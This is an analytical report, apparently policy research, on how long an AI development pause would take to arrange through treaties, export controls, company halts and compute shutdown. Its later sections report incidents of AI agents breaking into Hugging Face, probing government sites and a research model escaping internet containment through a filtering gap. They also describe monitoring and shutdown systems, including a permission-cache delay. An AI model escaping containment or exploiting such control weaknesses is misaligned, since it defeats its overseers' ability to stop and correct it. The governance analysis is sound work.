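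The crisis still made later agreements easier. Washington and Moscow had a working hotline within ten months, and the 1963 test ban was in force within a year. This fits the idea of making a rough deal first and a treaty later.

Two later interim deals took longer. The first American–Soviet limits on missile launchers, signed in May 1972 after thirty months of negotiation, froze numbers for five years while talks on a permanent treaty continued. Iran and six world powers agreed to freeze much of Iran's nuclear programme in November 2013, less than four months after a new Iranian president took office, though American and Iranian officials had already been meeting in secret. The freeze began in January 2014. The final deal, meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, took effect two years later.

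### Where the United States and China stand

The MIRI draft includes a six-stage path from today's situation to a full treaty. Scher and colleagues call it hypothetical and give no durations.

1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and rule out certain uses. Both countries start tracking chips and studying methods of verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels. Each year, the two governments tell each other in confidence what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are. They also give notice of large training runs.
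3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test the methods of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentration of power.
6. Superintelligence is developed, with safeguards in place.

The pause begins at stage four. If the second stage included even two of the yearly exchanges, it would last at least a year, and the negotiation would add more time. Once the treaty is in force, governments would monitor clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day 100, according to the draft. Bringing the smallest covered clusters under monitoring would take up to two years. The first-day target assumes that governments have been tracking the larger clusters before the treaty starts.

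American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made a broader promise in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted this promise among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

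The pace had picked up by then. Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls their first AI dialogue. During the visit they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, which China's Xinhua also reported in *Urgent* (2026). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it wasn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described the next dialogue as a chance to share testing methods and create the channel. So almost seven weeks after the September agreement, the channel apparently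 didn't exist yet.

In MIRI's terms, the promise about military decisions belongs to the first stage and the incident channel to the second. Neither government has announced exchanges about data centres or notice of training runs, and limits on training would come a stage later. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, and in the same week the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

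### Agreeing how it ends

Negotiators would also have to decide when the limits could be lifted, which drafts of AI treaties have mostly not addressed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only specify how a country can leave.

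Finke would start with a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. A fixed length is easy to verify and has good precedents, so it would suit an interim deal. But companies that expect the deal to lapse could use the time to prepare to race again, much as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during a testing moratorium.

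Negotiators would also have to settle how much notice a country must give before leaving. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government might sign Finke's version sooner because it could leave more easily, but that would also give the other side less reason to trust it.

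### Stopping at home first

The United States could halt its own companies and then negotiate, as Barnett and Scher suggest. The talks would then have to finish before China catches up with the halted American companies, rather than before the dangerous milestone arrives in the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take China about six months, Gan estimates twelve, and other guesses run to fourteen.

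That is tight compared with the treaties in the table. Talks took 9½ months for the Montreal Protocol and eleven for New START, so both would fit into twelve months but not six. No treaty in the table entered into force within fourteen months of the start of talks. An interim deal could be reached in time, and the United States would probably need one to keep its own halt going while officials negotiated the rest.

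Halts by one side have had mixed results. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained, and the test ban treaty took effect four months later. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the Americans to join him, but they kept testing, and he ended the halt after about eighteen months. Kennedy's halt came when both governments already wanted a treaty, and he gave up little because the United States had just finished a large series of tests. During an American halt on AI, China would get closer to the American frontier every month, so the United States would give up more the longer the halt lasted, and China would have a reason to drag out the talks.

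### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slower route called Plan A, a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, AI continues to improve under supervision until a pause in 2035, and the two countries restart development in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that enjoying the benefits of AI requires avoiding its risks.

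*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares Plan A to an arms control deal in which safety research continues, and contrasts it with Plan S, a complete and permanent pause. Plan A is meant to slow AI down immediately and stop it later, which gives governments six years to build up inspections and trust before the pause. Six years is longer than any ratification in the table and longer than most of the negotiations.

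The early part of the plan has much less slack. The agreement comes only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, so it must take effect within months. The two governments would also have to start talking well before 2029, unless they could reach a deal as quickly as the 1958 moratorium. The project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, the agreement in Plan A comes after AI can automate AI research, but MIRI wants a halt before then.

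### How many months to allow

An interim deal might take two to twelve months once both leaders want one. The lower figure is roughly the ten weeks that the 1958 moratorium took. The upper figure allows for a deal more like the Iranian freeze, with some secret talks beforehand and a couple of months to put it into effect. A few weeks may be enough if the terms are narrow and both sides are frightened, as in the missile crisis. But twelve months could be too few, since the United States and the Soviet Union spent thirty months on their missile freeze.

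A treaty would more likely take 20 to 60 months from the start of talks to entry into force. Four of the five completed treaties in the table fall within that range, and the INF Treaty took 78 months. If earlier talks had settled most of the text, governments might finish in about four months, as they did after Kennedy's speech in 1963.

Under the rule from the worked example, if the median forecast is 24 months away, an interim deal that takes two months works with a forecast up to 44 months wide, and one that takes twelve months works with a forecast up to 24 months wide. A treaty that takes 21 months needs a forecast no more than six months wide, and one that takes longer than 24 months would come too late even with a perfect forecast. If an AI treaty took 54 months, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the forecast were 31 months wide, governments would need to open talks almost six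 years before the median date. None of these figures includes the time it takes to persuade leaders to negotiate.

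## How long export controls take to limit computing power

The United States can stop selling AI chips to China without China's agreement. American companies design most of the chips that frontier developers use, and the US government can restrict their sale within days. Limiting China's computing power takes longer, because other countries that supply chips or chip-making machines have to adopt matching rules, and buyers keep the chips they already have. Export controls also leave American companies free to continue developing AI, so the controls can support a coordinated pause but can't replace one.

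### From decision to legal force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, can send a letter to a single company requiring a licence from the day it arrives. It can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. BIS sent notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022 (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*, 2022) and issued a general rule on 7 October. Limits on chip-making equipment applied the same day, and limits on advanced chips applied two weeks later (Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls*, 2022). To spare supply chains a sudden shock, BIS also issued a licence that let companies continue some work in China on products for other markets (BIS, 2022). The licence ran until April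 2023, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson (2022).

| Control | Announced | In force |
|---|---|---|
| US letters to Nvidia and AMD | Late August 2022 | At once |
| US rule on chips and equipment | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 |
| Dutch rule on equipment | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Japanese rule on equipment | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| US revision of the 2022 rule | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 (23 October for Nvidia's main AI chips) |
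| US AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Never enforced; companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply |
| US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | 9 April 2025 | At once; lifted in July 2025 |
| US rule on remote access | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 (17 February 2027 for existing services) |
| China's draft list of AI technologies | 16 October 2026 | Registration at once; the list itself after consultation |

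The longer delay often comes before the announcement. The 2022 rule set limits on a chip's processing power and on the speed of its connections to other chips. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that Nvidia responded with the H800, a weaker version of its H100 that met the limits. BIS took a year to revise the rule.

BIS took four years to restrict rented computing. It had concluded in 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody was allowed to ship to China. BIS (2026) issued a rule against such arrangements in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need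 a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than a threshold amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so smaller rentals remain legal. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Companies can react before a deadline. Ten days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Afterwards, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

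A long compliance period can also give opponents time to stop a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide and gave companies four months to prepare. The Trump administration abandoned it two days before they had to comply. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explains that officials were told not to enforce the rule, but it remained in the regulations. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.

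The controls on Nvidia's H20 chip began and ended faster. Nvidia had designed the chip to satisfy the 2023 limits, and China had bought almost $18 billion worth by the time the United States required a licence in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. So a government can withdraw a control within months without restoring the earlier trade.

### Waiting for allies

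The United States relies more on other countries' laws to control chipmaking machines than to control chips. It claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment. After the American rule of October 2022, Japan took nine and a half months to bring its own controls into force and the Netherlands almost eleven.

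Chinese factories used the time to buy chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, although ASML attributed much of the increase to older orders that it could finally fill.

Equipment controls take years to limit computing power, because factories keep the machines they have. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But the controls seem to have held China back a great deal over time. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used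 satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. These gaps took years to build up, so a government that expects a dangerous milestone in two years can't count on new equipment controls to limit computing power in time.

### What the buyer still has

China had computing power equivalent to about two million H100s at the end of 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the total.

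The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, then scaled up the sum by assuming that about a quarter of such cases become known. That rate is based on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, and could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Second, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

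Later evidence suggests that smuggling continued on at least this scale. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough to run about a million H100s with their servers and cooling. They also point out that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Part of that gap comes from record-keeping, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records its next stop. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

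Smuggling also tends to grow when legal supply shrinks. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force.

Rented computing could be even larger. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, about nine million were available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Chinese companies surely used much less than that, but even a tenth of it would have equaled almost half the computing power inside China.

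### If deliveries stopped today

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If a country's stock would have grown at that rate but no more chips arrive, it stays at its present level. After a year, it is 70% smaller than it would have been, because 1/3.3 is about 30%.

In practice, some chips would still reach the country. If its computing stock would have grown by a factor of G without controls, and it still gets a share f of the expected new computing power, its stock will be 1 + f × (G − 1) times today's level. The shortfall, as a fraction of the stock it would have had without controls, is (1 − f) × (1 − 1/G).

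In one forecast of China's new computing power in 2026, about 60% comes from legally imported Nvidia chips, 25% from Huawei's domestic production, and the rest from smuggled chips and chips that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei. On these figures, f would be 0.4 if the United States ended only the legal imports, and 0.25 if it also stopped the illegal supply.

| What happens to deliveries | Shortfall after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Stock after 24 months (today = 1) |
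|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stop | 45% | 70% | 91% | 1.0 |
| All stop, but the country has three months' supply in storage | 26% | 59% | 88% | 1.3 |
| Domestic chips continue (f = 0.25) | 34% | 52% | 68% | 3.5 |
| Domestic and illegal chips continue (f = 0.4) | 27% | 42% | 54% | 5.0 |

Growth may have slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a complete stop in new chips would leave computing power 37% below what it would otherwise have been after six months, 60% below after one year and 84% below after two years.

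The last column matters most for a pause. If domestic and illegal chips keep arriving, the country has five times today's computing power after two years, although that is less than half of what it expected. Even a complete stop in new chips would not reduce the computing power it already has. Old chips would not wear out soon enough to help, because cloud companies expect servers to last five or six years, and when a stock has more than tripled in a year, most of its chips are less than a year old.

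A small part of China's chip stock is also enough to exceed a treaty's limits. At ordinary efficiency, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations, the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in about three days. China has roughly 200 times as many. Keeping China under that cap would require inspectors to find and monitor chips that are already installed.

Better training methods would also make the frozen stock of chips more useful. At the slow end of Barnett's range, methods improve threefold each year. Combined with 3.3-fold annual growth in hardware, this multiplies a country's effective computing power by about ten a year. Without new chips, effective computing power would still triple each year, so any given advance would take about twice as long. At the fast end, where methods improve 60-fold a year, the same advance would take only about 30% longer without new chips. The slowdown could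 be greater than these estimates, since researchers need computing power to find better methods.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of these concern AI, including methods for designing stacked AI chips. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

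The Chinese government can act as quickly as the American one. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the government took comments on its draft AI export controls until 15 November, but required advance registration of some transfers from the day it published the draft. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said this requirement covered even exports already under way.

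However, the draft would do little to slow American developers, who don't depend on Chinese chips or models. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could therefore keep using Chinese models that run in China. US controls had a similar gap for rented chips until November.

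The draft could still affect a pause through politics. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might retaliate. If both sides keep adding controls, they may find it harder to negotiate a pause, although each would have more to offer in a deal.

### Which pauses controls can support

If the United States halted its own companies first, stopping chip deliveries to China would give it more time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues guess that China would otherwise catch up in six months. With no new chips, the slowdown calculated above would stretch this to between eight and twelve and a half months. The lower figure is more likely, because a follower that can copy the leader's methods needs less computing power. Eight months may be enough for an interim deal but not for a treaty. The controls would have to begin no later than the halt, and an earlier start would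 help more.

Some plans would need controls to substantially reduce China's computing power before the milestone. Halving that power relative to its expected path would take seven months if all chip deliveries stopped, 11 if domestic deliveries continued and 18 if illegal deliveries continued too. A 90-day grace period like the one in the remote access rule could add up to three months, bringing the longest lag to 21. If the median forecast is 24 months away, the forecast range can be up to 34 months wide with a seven-month lag, but only six months wide with a 21-month lag. The longer lags seem more realistic. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers both lax and strict enforcement of American controls and predicts something in between.

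Controls would work best against countries outside an agreement between the United States and China. Most of these countries have few AI chips and can't make their own, so if the two powers and their suppliers all stopped deliveries, their situation would be close to the one in the table's first row. A country with 10,000 H100s would keep them, but it couldn't build up to a million. Controls on these countries need the least warning, because the two governments could write them into the agreement and apply them from its first day.

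## How quickly AI companies decide to stop

A company that trains frontier models can stop a training run without a treaty or export rule. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped one about three hours after the model got past its internet restrictions. About five days later, OpenAI announced a halt to similar work across the company. No group of competing companies has yet stopped together.

### From a test result to an order

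Several frontier companies have published safety policies that describe what would make them hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine policies that include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Before a company can stop because of a threshold, it has to define the threshold, test a model against it, review the results, decide what to do and order the stop.

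Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI promises to deal with the risks before deploying it. The "Critical" threshold matters more for a pause because it requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

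OpenAI took 25 days to assess the only model it has publicly placed at the critical level. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, which it was still developing, might have critical hacking abilities. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. In the meantime, it applied its strictest security rules to Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools.

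OpenAI has a faster process for a model that misbehaves during training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This saves time because staff don't have to prove the danger is real before they stop.

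### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards) on its latest models intended for release.

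OpenAI announced this two-week pause on 18 August and attributed its caution to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It did not say when the pause started or ended. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the halt in July. If that is right, the halt came before the Astra finding and the break-in alone prompted it. OpenAI evidently acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it later conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

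Some work remained paused after the two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to check the safeguards. Many other jobs had yet to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

The September pause has a more precise record. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times for that day.

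| Step | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system raises an alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledges the alert | 3 minutes |
| Staff stop the run by hand, after the automatic shutdown fails | About 2½ hours |
| OpenAI announces a halt to similar work across the company | About 5 days |
| OpenAI resumes training | 6 days |

The failed shutdown caused most of the delay on the first day. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system shortens the process by hours, but the wider decision took days.

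The date of that wider decision is a little uncertain. OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), though people often date the whole pause from 20 September. Condon reports that the decision came on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the escape, but the bad publicity may also have affected the timing.

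The halt covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, with no live internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI did not restart the model that escaped and planned to train a replacement from scratch. It had promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI fixed the known gap during the eleven-day halt, but three weeks after the restart, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported several vulnerabilities in its internal systems that the company had not found.

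Both halts followed something that had already gone wrong. So did a smaller one in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company withdrew its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. A company can respond to an incident within days because there isn't much to argue about. But waiting for an incident gives no lead time, and if the first one is a catastrophe, a fast response does little good. A halt in response to a forecast, or to a test result that might be wrong, would probably take longer to agree on.

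The pauses were also short because OpenAI had specific faults to fix. A pause to give safety researchers time would have to last months, and the company would lose more ground to competitors every week.

### Getting competitors to stop too

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme in which one company's test result could lead several companies to stop. They wrote the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

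1. Companies, or outside testers, evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research papers.
3. The other companies hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed and put safeguards in place.
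5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, companies pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves on the conditions for pausing. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any client's model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. Sharing an auditor would probably be the fastest arrangement that needs no new law, because the auditor would see each result as soon as the test ended and its contracts would already allow it to tell the other clients.

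Alaga and Schuett's scheme leaves the hardest definitions open: how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and how similar two models must be for one's failure to pause both. If an OpenAI model fails a hacking test, Google could argue that its own model has a different design, so work on it can continue. Settling the dispute after the failure could take weeks.

OpenAI's summer pause didn't get as far as the third step. The public learned of it only on 18 August, too late for anyone to join. Anthropic then took the position that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but any company could make the same claim, and under a voluntary scheme nobody could check whether it was true.

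Alaga and Schuett's main legal worry was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to stop improving a product looks a lot like a cartel. They thought that passing messages through a third party might reduce the problem.

In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making an illegal agreement. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI said the same day that they agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei wrote that some talks about slowing down together would need a narrow waiver from the government. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wouldn't wait for a waiver. The next day, its policy chief said OpenAI had already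 been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four paying customers sued the companies under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The complaint relies on these public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The customers argue that no waiver exists, that the companies' talk of one proves they knew the risk, and that going ahead anyway proves intent. They want an injunction and triple damages.

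The customers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. If they win, American companies will still be free to pause alone, which helps their competitors, but it will be illegal for them to agree to pause together. Even while the case is undecided, it could add to the delay, because a company's lawyers would want to approve each message to a competitor. Congress or the antitrust agencies could remove this obstacle before any warning comes.

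### Whether companies keep their promises

A promise to pause saves time only if the company can tell when it applies. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking covers a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Reviewers could disagree about how many systems are "many" and which are well protected. Most other companies' policies are no more exact, though METR found that xAI and Magic, a start-up, heavily emphasised numerical benchmarks.

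Loose wording let OpenAI act on early evidence about Astra without waiting for a particular score. It also lets a company stop over a dangerous model that does badly on a benchmark, which can happen. In a coordinated pause, though, each company has to know when its competitors are obliged to stop, and outsiders can verify a number more easily than a judgement.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI was revising its framework in August, as Astra approached the highest threshold. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses, so the old promise no longer applied when it announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

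That month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February change, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, but this was just as true in 2023. Governments can plan little around a promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep.

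Requests from outside the companies have been no more effective. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't pause quickly. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

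The letter asked for a halt on a fixed date, without any test result to justify it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme, published six months later, would pause only the work related to a proven danger. Experts seemed open to such a pause. In a survey of 51 that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing in principle committed no one to act, and the survey didn't settle what "sufficiently" means.

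### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", a phrase the antitrust complaint now uses as evidence. Amodei, who heads an AI company, discussed the same problem in a September essay.

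In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier companies. They would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block dangerous training runs. A company whose new model was much stronger than its last one would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next.

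The waiting period has an advantage over a promise to pause because it begins automatically, without anyone having to decide to stop. It would also give evaluators some time. If an assessment took 25 days, as the Astra assessment did, five to nine weeks would remain to prepare safeguards. If the company had to notify the government at the start, officials would have two or three months of warning, roughly what the fastest interim deal between governments would need.

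Waiting two or three months before using each new model would not slow development very much. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months. If all progress stopped during the wait, the cycle would stretch to eight or nine months. But the company's researchers could keep working with the older model, so the delay would be shorter.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues for a standing requirement that companies produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes the full version, a rigorous safety case like those in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

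OpenAI has also promised to develop common standards with other companies "with or without government support". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) includes perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, among its suggested measures. Companies could compare these scores fairly easily, which would suit a shared trigger, but OpenAI has not proposed a value at which anyone would have to stop.

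In late September, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

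Neither deadline requires a company to stop anything. The auditors could still shorten a later pause, particularly if several companies chose the same auditor and let it pass on warnings, an arrangement similar to the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Hiring the auditors could take up to 93 days from the signing.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were asking for rules that would protect their own position. Large companies can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can, and a rule that slows everyone at the frontier helps preserve the current ranking. The customers suing the companies have a related complaint, that they would pay the same subscription for slower improvement.

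One reply to Sacks's charge is that the waiting period would mainly burden Anthropic and its closest competitors. A start-up whose models are well behind the frontier could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. Safety measures have also burdened the companies that adopt them. OpenAI reports serious delays to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Sacks's charge seems stronger against the audits and evaluators than against the wait. Whatever the companies' motives, the danger could still be real, and even the antitrust complaint doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

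### How many days to allow

A single company might take between five days and four weeks to halt all its frontier training. The lower figure is how long OpenAI took to respond to the September escape, and the upper one allows for a disputed test result that takes as long to confirm as Astra's did. Both figures come from one company in one summer. A company whose leaders doubted the danger, or feared a competitor more, could take far longer or refuse to stop.

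A joint halt is complete only when the slowest company stops. Suppose each of four companies is equally likely to take any time between 5 and 25 days, independently of the others. On average, a single company would then take 15 days, and the slowest of the four would take 21. With some extra time for notification and legal review, companies that had already agreed on a trigger and had legal permission to coordinate could probably all stop within one to five weeks.

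Without such an agreement, a 16-week lag looks optimistic. Roughly 16 weeks separate 12 September, when the heads of four companies publicly favoured slowing down, from the accord's first deadline on 31 December. By then the companies will have auditors and safety teams but will not have halted. If a forecast's median is 24 months away, the rule from the worked example would allow the forecast to be about 46 months wide with a four-week lag and about 41 with a 16-week lag.

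## How quickly computing can be shut down and checked

OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A rival government would need far longer to confirm that the work had stopped and that nobody was continuing it elsewhere. The decision lag of a coordinated pause includes the time this checking takes.

### Seconds: stopping a model's output

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the 35-second figure. The system tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them from one place. Separate software monitors what the models write and do, and if it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), when the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The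 delay, which OpenAI is trying to remove, comes from a temporary store of permissions that can be slightly out of date.

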